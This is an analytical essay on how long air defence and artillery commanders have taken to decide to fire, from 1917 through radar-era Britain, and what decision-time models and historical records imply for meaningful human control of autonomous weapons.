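# How long commanders took to decide in air defence and artillery, and what it implies for meaningful human control

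## What decision time measures and what meaningful human control requires

Decision time is the time a commander or weapon crew takes to decide whether to fire. It is now publicly debated because of autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Advocates of more automation say that missiles, drones and computers have made combat too fast for people. Campaigners against autonomous weapons reply that a person with no time to think is not in control. Air defence crews and artillery units have worked against deadlines since the First World War, and their logs, along with accident inquiries and experiments, provide evidence of how fast people decided.

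Those records are hard to compare because people use "decision time" for several different intervals. One historian counts from the first radar contact to the explosion, while another counts from when an officer heard a question to when he answered it. Their figures for the same event may both be right and still differ by a factor of thirty or more.

### The steps of an engagement

Almost any use of a weapon at a distance follows the same steps. A person or a sensor detects something. A report of it has to reach whoever can act, and somebody has to identify it. A commander decides whether to attack. The order then goes to the weapon, a crew carries it out, and the shell or missile takes effect a little later.

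The artillery mission below is invented, with times chosen for easy arithmetic. An observer on a hill sees three trucks towing guns pull up beside a wood.

| Step | What happens | Time taken | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The observer sees the trucks | – | 10:00:00 |
| Report | He works out their position and gets through on a busy radio net | 2 min 30 s | 10:02:30 |
| Identify | Headquarters confirms that the trucks are hostile and that no friendly troops or civilians are near | 6 min | 10:08:30 |
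| Decide | The commander hears the result and orders fire | 20 s | 10:08:50 |
| Order | The order reaches the battery, which calculates how to aim | 1 min 30 s | 10:10:20 |
| Carry out | The crews aim, load and fire | 1 min 50 s | 10:12:10 |
| Effect | The shells fly and land | 40 s | 10:12:50 |

*Command decision time* is the time between the commander having the information and giving the order. In this case it is 20 seconds. (This is a working label, not a term of doctrine.) *Response time* runs from detection, or from the request for fire, to the effect. Measured from detection, it is 12 minutes 50 seconds, of which command decision time is less than 3 percent. If a computer had made the decision instantly, the shells would have landed 20 seconds sooner. A clearer radio channel might have saved more time.

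The measured time depends on when timing starts. An officer assessing the battery would start at the commander's order and get 4 minutes. A clerk at headquarters would start when the call for fire (the observer's request to the guns) arrived and get 10 minutes 20 seconds.

It is hard to decide when the commander "has the information". If he had been listening to the radio since 10:02:30, he would have been considering the matter for six minutes before the last check came back, and 20 seconds would badly understate his deliberation. Or he might have told his staff at breakfast to fire on any towed gun near that wood, in which case he made the real decision hours earlier and the 20 seconds were a formality. If the log records only the time of the order, nobody can tell which of these happened.

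In real doctrine, the moment of decision is even harder to isolate. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on an unplanned target into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, a sequence that airmen call the kill chain. Approval is part of the "target" step, in which staff also check the rules of engagement (the standing directives on when they may use force), go through the no-strike list, estimate harm to civilians and choose a weapon. This step can be the longest because it includes so many requirements. Its length is therefore a very poor measure of how long the person with authority spent thinking. Staff may also work on several steps at once, so, unlike in the table, the durations do not always add up neatly to the response time.

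"Reaction time" is similarly ambiguous. In a psychology laboratory, it means the interval between a signal and a person's first response, such as pressing a key when a light comes on, and it involves hardly any judgement. In a U.S. Air Force publication, it means the interval between sensor and shooter, which includes several people and the links between them. According to that publication, commanders can greatly shorten this interval by setting clear objectives and priorities before anyone has identified a target. The interval is then shorter because someone made part of the decision before it began.

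Communication delays are separate from both. An order has to be sent, received and understood, and each step can add delay. *Call for Indirect Fire*, a Marine Corps Training Command handout for new officers, opens with a reconnaissance team in Vietnam that has found an enemy camp. A marine whispers a correction and the order to fire for effect, which takes seconds to say, and the rounds come in "a few minutes later". The story is not a timed record, but it illustrates how little of the total time giving the order can take.

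Gunners have good reason to care mostly about the long interval, because a late shell may do little good. *FM 6-30*, a manual published by the U.S. Marine Corps, calls for minimising the "time lag between target acquisition and effects on the target". But response time is a poor guide to human control. A twelve-minute response can include twenty seconds of judgement or none, and a battery that cuts its response to five minutes may leave its commander as much time to decide as before.

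### Who sets the clock

How long a commander can take to decide depends on the time available, which runs from the detection of a threat or target to the last moment when acting still helps. Some analysts divide this by the time needed and call the result a speed ratio. Air defence and artillery differ in who sets the time available.

In air defence, the attacker determines how much time the commander has to decide. If a ship's radar first picks up a missile 24 kilometres away, and the missile flies at 300 metres a second, it arrives in 80 seconds. The captain has to fire before then, because the interceptor needs time to reach the missile. Nuclear missiles allow more time, but in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) put the usual time from launch to impact at under 30 minutes. They call this an *inherent* scarcity of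 time.

In artillery and air strikes, the time available to decide may depend on the target, on troops who need help, or on the commander's own plan. When a target is moving, Air Force staff estimate its "window of vulnerability" and revise the estimate as they follow it. If they lose track of it, they may have to start again from the fix or even the find step. When troops under attack ask for help, there is no sharp deadline. More people may die with each minute of delay, but late help can still be worth having. Often the commander sets the timetable himself, as when he plans a bombardment for dawn the day after tomorrow. Whether the target can move does not determine which of these time limits applies. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting*, an older edition of its doctrine, warns against linking planned attacks with fixed targets and unplanned ones with mobile targets. The distinction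 depends on whether there is enough time to put the target into a plan.

Pressure can also come from inside the organisation. Amoroso and colleagues call scarcity *induced* when superiors expect people to keep up with a machine's output. Their example is the Israeli army's approval of computer-generated targets in Gaza, for which they rely on press investigations and anonymous sources. That is weaker evidence than a log or an inquiry, but the distinction doesn't depend on it. If the ship's captain takes an extra minute, he may lose the ship, whereas a headquarters that has imposed the pace can often slow down to allow that minute, though this means fewer attacks or a target that gets away.

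### Where meaningful human control came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" dates from April 2013. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British non-governmental organisation Article 36 asked the UK government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Wood (2026), who writes on the ethics of autonomous systems, credits the wording to Article 36's Richard Moyes.

Article 36's paper replied to a British doctrine note of 2011. The note argued that once an unmanned aircraft could search an area for a type of target and report what it found, letting it fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. Meanwhile, ministers were promising Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 asked what this promise meant. It pointed out that someone always sets some parameters for a machine's mission, so if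 that alone counts as control, the promise rules out nothing. A House of Commons exchange in June 2013, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), did not clear this up. The minister said that a few defensive systems could operate in automatic mode, but that a person was always involved in setting the parameters.

Article 36 named three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 mentioned time only when it added that control ceases to be meaningful if a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need "specific timely consideration", and it gave no number of seconds.

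Three years later, Article 36 (2016) added time to the list in a background paper for a UN meeting in Geneva. The paper asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information, "timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention", and accountability. It also ruled out control that is human in name only, where someone presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding what is going on.

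In that paper, a decision can fail to be "timely" because it is too old as well as because it is too hurried. The longer a weapon operates by itself, and the larger the area it covers, the more people and vehicles will have come and gone since anyone looked. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) uses the example of the Israeli Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radars. Whoever launches it may have had plenty of time to decide, but their information may be nine hours out of date when it strikes.

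Later definitions vary in wording but mostly draw on the same elements: information, time, the ability to intervene, and accountability. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) requires that people have sufficient time, information and awareness of the situation. The Red Cross criteria of 2021, which Amoroso and colleagues take as their starting point, call for limits on how long and how widely a weapon operates, and for a person able to step in or switch it off. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that even people who favour the requirement have not settled how much of each element is enough. States are still negotiating over the requirement, and by 2025 the UN expert group was writing of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead of "meaningful human control".

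They also disagree about what people should have control over. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* lists weapon systems, their critical functions, and individual attacks as candidates. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) refers to control over selecting and engaging targets. The choice changes what a decision time means. If an attack is one salvo at one aircraft, the relevant time is what the crew had before firing, but if it is everything a swarm does in a day, a planner can claim to have spent a week on it. Article 36 feared that the word "attack" would be stretched in this way.

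Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, criticises all three of the 2013 requirements. She argues that the law of armed conflict already demands adequate information, and that accountability comes after the attack and so cannot affect how the weapon behaves. She also objects that making a person authorise each attack gives up the speed for which armies want autonomy. This is a real drawback of human control, but it does not show that the control would be meaningless.

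### In the loop and on the loop

Much of this debate uses military shorthand for how much control a person has over a weapon. According to *The Reality of Autonomous Systems* on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, a person is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot attack until he or she takes a positive action to authorise it. A person is *on the loop* if the weapon attacks by itself and he or she can only override it. Wood adds *off the loop* for a weapon nobody can guide or stop after launch.

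In practice, the arrangements differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If an operator in the loop runs out of time, the weapon does not fire, and an incoming missile may hit the ship. With an operator on the loop, the same delay lets the weapon fire, perhaps at an airliner.

A hypothetical case in the same Modern War Institute article shows how easily the two can be confused. An armed drone finds enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and sends its operators a request to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still thinking. With one second left, the drone has received no answer, so it fires and kills six noncombatants. The designers had set it to treat silence as consent, so the operator was on the loop, with about fourteen seconds to say no, although the request for approval suggested a person in the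 loop. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only about the operator's control. Her example supports this, because whoever decided what silence would mean had far longer than fourteen seconds to think about it.

So a person's position in relation to a decision only partly shows how much control they have. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) focuses on how, and to what extent, people keep control over a process, whatever their position. Legislators still use the older vocabulary. A bipartisan bill that members of the US House introduced in July 2026 would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses. Because of the "or", oversight alone might satisfy the requirement. *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), a commentary in Small Wars Journal, argues that the matter cannot be reduced to "who clicks last".

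### Time among the other elements

Weighing a decision takes time, and van Diggelen and colleagues say that control is meaningful only when the person has sufficient time. But having enough time does not guarantee control. An officer with ten minutes and a false radar picture does not control the outcome, and neither does one who sees the error after launch and cannot recall the missile.

The elements also trade off against one another. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that using artificial intelligence to spot nuclear launches faster would give leaders more minutes to think, as some planners hope. Given the stakes, someone has to check whether the machine is right, and checking takes longer when nobody can see how the machine reached its conclusion, so it may use up the minutes saved. They have no measured times to support this reasoning. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the time needed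 as a constant of human psychology, because it depends on what the person has to check.

People can also decide beforehand. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish *prior control*, which people exercise before the moral problem arises, from *realtime control*, which they exercise while it is happening. Prior control gives people time to deliberate but relies on older and less complete information, while people exercising realtime control have current information but may not have time to deliberate. A guided torpedo that hits the ship its crew chose is only carrying out their decision. It is harder to say this of a naval mine set to explode at a certain acoustic signature, and harder still of an unmanned vessel that classifies a contact as a threat and attacks it. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) explores a formal version of prior control in which a commander agrees in advance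 what a system may do in faster-than-human operations.

Wood goes further and argues that even an off-the-loop weapon can be under meaningful human control if its user has set tight enough limits on where, when and against what it operates. He compares it to a thermostat, which stays under its owner's control even when the owner isn't thinking about it. Article 36 had already denied that setting such limits is enough. They disagree more about how well a person can foresee the situation in which the weapon will act than about how many seconds a decision should take. A person can foresee this fairly well for a gun that shoots down incoming shells, but much less well for a weapon released over a town. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that the autonomy of defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome has gone unchallenged in international forums. Any single figure for decision time, such as the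 five seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation propose in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, has to cover both cases.

In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof observes that the debate over autonomous weapons looks narrowly at the operator and the weapon at the moment of use, and assumes that people did exercise control in past and present operations. States and campaigners talk of *maintaining* human control, but whether gunners and air defence commanders had the time to exercise it is a question of fact.

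## Models that compare the speed of a threat with the speed of command

The claim that war has become too fast for people compares the time a threat leaves for a decision with the time people need to decide. Anyone who makes this claim should be able to give both times in minutes or seconds, but writers on the subject often give neither.

Lone Star Analysis, an American analytics company, published *Rule of Law, and Military History and “Meaningful Human Control”* in September 2024 as the second of four articles on military AI. The article does not time any decisions, define a ratio between the speed of a threat and the speed of command, or give a number of seconds below which a person has lost control. Its history is mostly legal, running from the Lieber Code, the rules of conduct that the Union Army issued in 1863, to the recent bans on landmines and cluster munitions. It argues that states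 adopt restraints on weapons slowly and then cheat. The only military operations it discusses are the gas attacks of the First World War and Japan's campaigns in China from 1931, which it uses as examples of states ignoring or outpacing the law. (It dates the Nanjing massacre to 1942, about five years late.)

Lone Star would limit AI according to the task. It wants to keep AI away from decisions to launch American nuclear weapons because the technology isn't mature or dependable enough. It opposes any limit on using AI to assess enemy radars and networks, because software can change their signals instantly and people cannot follow. It places everything else in a "vast grey zone". The third article, Lone Star's *Risks in Current AI Adoption Strategies Among the Western Allies* (2024), makes the stronger claim that human analysis has "no hope of keeping up" with such signals. Lone Star doesn't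 measure how often the signals change or how long an analyst takes, though the claim may well be true.

The opening article, Lone Star's *The Citizen’s View of “Meaningful Human Control”* (2024), mentions the automatic guns that protect warships from threats appearing "faster than a human operator can react". Most of the article is about a poll in which Lone Star asked 6,100 people in Japan, Germany, Britain and the United States about hypothetical missile attacks, in 2023 and again in 2024. When respondents had to pick one policy for all the scenarios, they most often chose to have people guide the computer but let it make "fast decisions" alone. The poll did not define "fast", so some respondents may have had two seconds in mind and others ten minutes. The summary article, Lone Star's *Executive Summary of the Series*, describes meaningful human control as people controlling the limits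 of what computers do, within the law. This is close to the prior control of van Diggelen and colleagues, and it gives no figure for time either.

### Working out a speed ratio

A few quantities are enough to work out both times. Suppose that a radar detects a threat at distance $d_0$, that the defenders have to stop it before it comes closer than $d_1$ (the last useful distance), and that it approaches at a steady speed $v$. Then

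$$\text{time available} = \frac{d_0 - d_1}{v}$$

$$\text{time needed} = t_{\text{report}} + t_{\text{identify}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{order}} + t_{\text{carry out}}$$

$$\text{speed ratio} = \frac{\text{time available}}{\text{time needed}}$$

A ratio below 1 means the action comes too late. Like "command decision time", the ratio is a working tool for comparing cases, not an established measure.

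The time available to a crew depends on the last useful distance as well as the distance at which they detect the threat. The captain whose radar picked up a missile 24 kilometres away had 80 seconds until impact. But if wreckage from a close hit could still strike his ship, the crew may have to destroy the missile at least 3 kilometres out. At 300 metres a second, the missile covers the other 21 kilometres in 70 seconds.

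In an invented example with slower aircraft, a bomber raid appears on radar 100 miles short of the line where fighters have to meet it. It flies at 200 miles an hour, so the defenders have 30 minutes. Reporting and identifying the raid takes 4 minutes, the commander's decision takes 2, and the fighters need 20 to take off and climb. The ratio of time available to time needed is 30/26, or 1.15, and the fighters arrive with four minutes to spare.

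If the bombers fly at 300 miles an hour, the defenders have 20 minutes and still need 26, so the ratio is 0.77. An instant decision would cut the time needed to 24 minutes, and the fighters would still be four minutes late.

| Case | Available | Needed | Ratio | Longest decision that is still in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mph, seen 100 miles out | 30 min | 26 min | 1.15 | 6 min |
| 300 mph, seen 100 miles out | 20 min | 26 min | 0.77 | none |
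| The same, with an instant decision | 20 min | 24 min | 0.83 | none |
| 300 mph, seen 150 miles out | 30 min | 26 min | 1.15 | 6 min |
| 300 mph, seen 100 miles out, fighters already in the air and 10 minutes away | 20 min | 16 min | 1.25 | 6 min |

This defence fails against anything faster than about 231 miles an hour if the commander takes two minutes to decide, and against anything faster than 250 if he decides instantly. An instant decision therefore helps only against raids that fly between those two speeds. A longer-ranged radar or a standing patrol helps far more, without cutting into the commander's six minutes.

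Those six minutes, the time left for the decision after every other step, are a better indicator of human control than the ratio. A ship's crew who need 61 of their 70 seconds also have a ratio of 1.15, but they have nine seconds of slack instead of four minutes. The five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation propose would make no difference to the bomber commander, but would use up more than half the slack of a ship whose weapons now fire automatically.

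### When raids queue

So far the commander has had one raid to deal with. If he takes 2 minutes to decide on each raid and a new one appears every 3 minutes, he has a minute to spare before the next. If raids appear every 1.5 minutes, he falls half a minute further behind with each raid. After an hour, 40 raids have appeared and he has decided on 30, so 10 are waiting.

The defence fails long before that. A raid at 200 miles an hour leaves four minutes to spare, and the ninth raid's wait in the queue uses all four. The tenth raid appears thirteen and a half minutes after the first, waits four and a half minutes and gets through, even though its ratio, considered alone, is 1.15, the same as for all the others.

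Real raids come at irregular intervals, which makes waits longer. If they arrive at random, one every 3 minutes on average, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 2 minutes, as long as the decision itself, even though the commander is idle a third of the time. If four arrive together, the fourth waits 6 minutes and gets through.

A commander who has fallen behind can give some of the raids to a deputy, treat several as one and decide once, or spend less time on each. At a minute and a half per raid he keeps up again, but the figures don't record what he has stopped checking.

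The commander can also decide before the raids come, as under the advance directives that Devitt proposes. The ratio then counts his decision time as zero seconds, however long he spent deciding.

The ratio's worst flaw is that it doesn't measure whether the decision is right. Suppose the commander could spend three more minutes comparing the 200-mile-an-hour raid with the flight plans of friendly aircraft. His ratio would drop from 1.15 to 30/29, or 1.03, so he scores better by skipping the check. If the aircraft were his own bombers coming home, his fighters would intercept them with four minutes to spare, and his ratio would still be 1.15.

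### The bomber's run to London

In *The widening margin*, a post on his blog Airminded, the historian Brett Holman uses real aircraft to illustrate the problem that speed posed for the air defence of Britain. For each British bomber from the First World War to the 1940s, he plotted the time it would take to fly the 50 miles from the coast to London at maximum speed. For each fighter, he plotted the time it would take to climb to the bombers' height. Before radar, ground observers could report raiders only once they crossed the coast. On that basis, the gap between the two times fell from about 15 minutes in the First World War to less than 5 in the Second.

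Holman then added radar to the model. The Chain Home stations, which came into operation in 1939, had an effective range of 120 miles, so a bomber still had 170 miles to fly when it was detected, instead of 50. This gave the defenders around 40 minutes' warning and increased the margin to more than half an hour. Holman also modelled acoustic mirrors, huge concrete dishes that focused the sound of engines, which the Air Ministry had been studying. Even with a generous assumed range of 25 miles, they would have given a margin of only about 10 minutes.

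A bomber that took 40 minutes to cover 170 miles was flying at about 255 miles an hour, and would cover the last 50 miles in about 12 minutes. If the margin was just under 5 minutes, the fighter must have needed 7 or 8 minutes to climb. By this rough estimate, radar raised the ratio from about 1.6 to more than 5 without making decisions any faster.

Both figures are too high because Holman assumed that the command system took no time. He knew that people needed time to report and collate sightings, choose squadrons and give them orders, but he left it out because he had no reliable figure. He mentions in a footnote that the historian John Ferris gives 2.5 to 5 minutes for London's defences in 1918. Five minutes would have reduced the ratio to about 1 without radar, but left it above 3 with radar. The omitted time could therefore have been decisive before 1939, but would have mattered much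 less afterwards.

Holman's data are rough. He used British bombers in place of German ones, took climb rates from Wikipedia, and more or less guessed the height of the raids, from 10,000 feet in the 1910s to 25,000 in the 1940s. He calls the result "not fit for any purpose, probably including this one". That is too harsh a verdict on the radar finding, since no plausible error in a climb rate would cancel out an extra 120 miles. But a margin of "less than 5" minutes could easily be 8 minutes or zero.

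He also raises a difficulty with the deadline itself. Even without early warning, fighters could catch the bombers on their way home, and if they shot down enough of them the enemy might have to stop. A defender who thinks this way has much more time, because intercepting the bombers is still useful after they reach London. A defender who expects the first raid to cause massive casualties can't wait for the return journey. The two have different deadlines even with the same aircraft and radar, because they disagree about what would still help.

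One of Holman's readers, who had been reading a German fighter wing's war diaries, commented that fighters needed to be in the air early and in the right position, and that they fared badly when they climbed into the middle of a raid. A defender needed good information and the ability to work out the enemy's intentions, as well as enough time to act on them. Holman agreed, though his graphs show only the time.

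### Seventeen steps against a missile

Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) divided the time needed much more finely in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a four-person master's project at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. They used published data on Chinese weapons and American radars to work out how long a threat would be in view. They then simulated whether the defenders could finish 17 steps, from collecting sensor data to authorising a second shot, in that time. They ran each version of the simulation 1,000 times, varying the step times by up to 10 percent.

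| Threat and radar | Time available | Who does the work | Runs completed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WZ-8 drone, long-range warning radar | 58.65 min | People only | 1,000 |
| DF-21D missile, long-range warning radar | 9.72 min | People decide the riskier steps | 0 |
| The same | 9.72 min | More automation on six steps | 1,000 |
| DF-17 hypersonic missile, naval radar | 1.51 min | Computer only | 835 |

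Nobody timed any people for these results, so they don't prove that people can cope with a slow drone but not with a fast missile. The team had no open data on how long the steps take. Instead, they divided the 58.65 minutes that the drone allows by the 17 steps, which gives 3.45 minutes a step. They therefore assumed that the human crew would succeed against the drone. The same method would have given people more than ten minutes for each step if the drone had needed three hours to arrive, and would have had them finish all 17 steps in ten minutes if it had needed only ten.

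The computer's speed comes from the same kind of division. Dividing 1.51 minutes among 17 steps gives about five seconds each, which is a very long time for software to issue an order. The team also report that automation has to save about 97 percent of the human time to beat the fastest missile. That figure comes from the flight times of a drone and a missile, since 1.51 minutes is 2.6 percent of 58.65, and does not measure anyone's abilities. They also find that observing affects the total more than deciding does. This was almost certain from the method, because every step got the same share of the time, and seven of the 17 steps come under observing and three under deciding.

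The middle scenario is the most relevant to human control. The team rated how risky it would be to automate each step and used the rating to set the step's level of automation, on a scale from 1 (a person does everything) to 10 (the computer does everything). They rated two steps riskiest: checking whether friendly forces are nearby and choosing how to attack. They set both at level 3, where the computer offers options and a person decides. With these settings, the missile got through in all 1,000 runs. They then saved time by raising the level of automation for six steps, including the two riskiest, and the defence succeeded every time. They concluded that responding in time would probably require accepting more risk.

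The 9.72 minutes of warning doesn't match the team's other figures. They list the DF-21D's range as 12,000 kilometres, its speed as 205.8 kilometres a minute and the radar's range as 4,828 kilometres, which would put the missile in view for 23 minutes. The version with more human decisions would have needed at most about 22 minutes, even if every step with a person deciding took as long as an unaided one, so it would have been in time. The listed missile range is probably a mistake, because a range of 2,000 kilometres would give 9.72 minutes. Either way, 14 more minutes of warning would have allowed a response in time without automating those six steps.

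Several of the simplifications favour the defence. The missile flies straight at constant speed, the radar always detects it, and the interceptor always destroys it. The time available runs until the missile reaches its target, with no earlier point after which a response would be too late. The team allowed about six seconds for sensors, networks and weapons combined, which leaves almost nothing for the interceptor's flight. At the speed they list for the Navy's Standard Missile 2, an interceptor would travel about 7 kilometres in six seconds. They also dropped two Army radars with ranges of 10 and 20 kilometres because these gave well under a minute to respond, so the cases where people have the least time are missing. Each run has only one threat, so no queue can form. The team acknowledge most of these limitations, and their first recommendation for future work is to collect real data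 on human timing.

A run counts as a success if the defenders finish before the missile arrives. The team remark that slower aircraft are easier to confuse with commercial ones than fast missiles are, but the simulated target is always hostile and there are no airliners, so deciding faster can never produce a worse result.

*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2*, from INSS, a research institute at the U.S. National Defense University, argues for running other functions at machine speed while a person keeps the decision. In its view, automating the decision as well would keep all the functions in step, but with an unacceptable loss of accountability. The Navy simulation gives no reason to rule out keeping a person in that role, even in the 1.51-minute case. If software took a tenth of a second for each of the 14 steps that don't involve deciding, people would have more than 80 seconds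 for the three that do. That estimate is optimistic, because a radar needs time to establish a track.

### Boyd's loop

Jones and colleagues sorted their 17 steps into observe, orient, decide and act, the four stages of the OODA loop. The loop comes from John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. In *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, Stephen Robinson describes the basic idea as moving through this cycle faster than the enemy, who becomes disoriented and finally panics. He quotes the historian Martin van Creveld, who compared the loser to a chess player who gets one move for every two his opponent makes.

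Boyd was comparing two opponents with each other, while the speed ratio compares a crew's speed with a deadline. The staff who planned an attack might panic if the defence changes faster than they can adjust their plans for the next one, but a captain's speed does not affect how a missile on a fixed course behaves. The loop is therefore more useful for explaining a campaign or a dogfight than the 70 seconds before impact.

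*Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments* (2022) makes the idea more precise by assigning a time interval to each of the four stages. Its model also nests loops inside one another, from the fire control of a close-range weapon, which is the shortest, to slower outer loops. A gun crew may complete many cycles while a headquarters completes one, so a promise to speed up "the loop" is unclear unless it specifies which loop. Better communications can move a decision into a slower loop. According to *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, an article from Marine Corps University, new technology has let political and strategic leaders control the battlefield in real time down to the tactical level, and may centralise command too much. A general who can watch every engagement may want to approve each one, which adds his decision time to the total time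 needed.

Boyd's best-known evidence came from the Korean War. By the usual account, American F-86 Sabres shot down ten Soviet-built MiG-15s for every Sabre they lost. This puzzled him, because the two aircraft were about equal on paper and the MiG climbed and accelerated better. Boyd thought the Sabre's bubble canopy let its pilot see more, and its hydraulic controls let him change manoeuvre more quickly. The Sabre pilot could therefore get through his decision loop faster than the MiG pilot.

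Robinson objects that there was much less to explain. He used the 10:1 figure himself in a 2021 book, and he credits the historian Michael Hankins with correcting him. Later estimates are lower and vary widely. Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson put the ratio at about 5.8:1, and Thomas McKelvey Cleaver puts it between 1.1:1 and 1.5:1. Cleaver says that the Air Force did not count a Sabre as a combat loss if it got back to base, even if it never flew again. He also says that by 1952 the Air Force accepted gun-camera film as proof of a kill even when the film did not show the MiG going down.

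Some MiG losses had nothing to do with which pilot decided faster. The aircraft could flip into a spin at very high speed, and a Sabre pilot firing at the time would probably have credited his own bullets. Sabre pilots also waited above airfields to attack MiGs that were taking off or landing. Igor Seidov, a Russian historian, attributes almost half the losses of two Soviet divisions between January and August 1952 to such attacks.

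Dildy and Thompson also break their estimate down by opponent, and this breakdown weakens Boyd's explanation more than the lower total does. The Sabres' kill ratio was 1.4:1 against two elite Soviet divisions and about 9:1 against all other MiGs. The canopy and controls were the same in both cases, so most of that sixfold difference probably came from the training and experience of the MiG pilots.

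A defender of Boyd could fairly reply that training is part of the loop, because an experienced pilot orients himself faster. But that makes the theory very hard to test, because any victory can then count as a sign of a faster loop. Someone would have to time both pilots to check, and nobody in Robinson's account did. When Rodger Spiller of the Army's staff college criticised the Korean data in the early 1980s, Boyd answered that the loop came from work on the YF-16 and YF-17 prototypes, not from Korea. If so, the lower kill ratio doesn't refute the theory, but it does remove the example that Robinson thinks did most to spread it.

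Towards the end of his life Boyd added feedback between the stages and several routes through them, but Robinson finds that this version has had little influence. The version that spread emphasises completing the loop before the opponent does. In Boyd's scheme, the quality of a decision depends above all on orientation, where the pilot makes sense of what he has seen. Timing the decision does not show whether he has done this correctly, since a Sabre pilot could mistake another Sabre for a MiG and open fire within three seconds.

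## Air defence command in the historical record, 1917 to the 1960s

Holman had no reliable figure for how long the command system took. The British commanders who ran the defences left some figures in their despatches, reports and memoirs, but few are measurements, and almost none covers the time the commander himself took to decide.

### Ashmore's map

German bombers attacked London in daylight in the summer of 1917, and in August Major-General Edward Ashmore took command of the London Air Defence Area. Its observers were spread over dozens of miles. According to WordDisk's *London Air Defence Area*, their reports went to a central office at Horse Guards, where telephone operators marked each sighting on a large map. The colour of each marker matched a coloured section on a clock face, so anyone looking at the map could tell roughly how old a report was. Staff around the map passed the information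 to 25 regional control rooms, which copied the part they needed.

Ashmore's *Air Defence* (1929) says that it usually took no more than half a minute from an observer seeing an aircraft to its counter appearing on his map. Holman mentions John Ferris's figure of 2.5 to 5 minutes for London's defences in 1918. The two figures may both be right, since Ashmore timed only the report, while Holman wanted a figure for the whole process from sighting to order. If so, the report took between a tenth and a fifth of the time, and people spent the rest making sense of it and deciding what to do. But the full network started work only in September 1918, about four months after the last aeroplane raid on London. Ashmore's half minute therefore describes practice rather than real raids, and he published it eleven years later.

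From a gallery above the map, Ashmore could speak to his subordinate commanders and direct the defence as the counters moved. He had made many of the decisions beforehand by arranging his weapons in rings, with guns and searchlights outside, fighters in the middle and more guns in the city. Gun crews could largely tell from their position whether friendly aircraft might be overhead. For most of the war, pilots had no radio telephone, so a commander could do little to correct an order once they had taken off.

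According to *The Bombing of London*, a United Press Association news report on his book, Ashmore thought that no defence could keep raiders from reaching London, but that heavy enough losses would make the attempts die out. He was thus, in Holman's terms, a defender for whom shooting down a bomber on its way home was still useful.

### From radar station to squadron

Jordan, an air power historian at King's College London, argues that Britain won in 1940 because it had kept developing its air defence between the wars. Ashmore's gridded map and coloured counters were still used in the Second World War, but he had nothing that could detect bombers far out to sea.

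Radar's first big air defence exercise, in 1936, went badly. Robert Hanbury Brown was one of the three operators, and Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* reproduces his recollections. Flying boats played the invaders, and the radar station's staff heard their engines at about the moment the first weak echoes appeared. They just had time to send a few positions to Fighter Command before the aircraft passed overhead. The plan had been to show these positions automatically, as a bright spot on a map drawn on a cathode-ray tube, but the device was so unreliable that the staff soon switched to the telephone. In 1937 researchers began working with the RAF on what became the filter room, where people compared reports from several stations.

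The RAF was also testing how to guide fighters to a bomber at Biggin Hill. Controllers first calculated courses using trigonometry and mechanical calculators, until the station commander lost patience with the machines and directed a perfect interception by eye. The scientist Henry Tizard then gave them a rule of thumb based on an isosceles triangle. By the end of 1936, more than nine in ten interceptions succeeded if the bombers' height was known and did not change, but only about six in ten succeeded if the bombers changed height or the fighters arrived below them.

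Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command from 1936 to 1940, described the finished system in *The Battle of Britain* (Dowding, 1946), a despatch of August 1941 that the government published five years later. He put the average effective range of the main radar stations at about 80 miles, and said they could reach nearly 200 in the best conditions but missed anything below 1,000 feet. Holman had assumed 120 miles. With Dowding's average, Holman's 40 minutes of warning for London falls to about 31.

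According to Radar Pages' *RAF Radar Home*, a station's crew read the range from a scale on the display and the bearing from a dial, plotted the position on a gridded board, and telephoned the grid reference to the filter room. The filter room was at Fighter Command's headquarters, Bentley Priory. Stations often disagreed about where a formation was, so a filterer had to judge when the counters on the table made a believable track. Placing an arrow early risked sending fighters after nothing, but waiting for another plot to make the track more certain let the bombers come closer.

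Dowding considered identification the filter room's most difficult and most important task. Officers from Bomber and Coastal Commands sat there with details of their commands' flights. During 1940, a device that altered the radar echo of British aircraft also became generally available. After identification, the filter room passed the tracks to the operations rooms.

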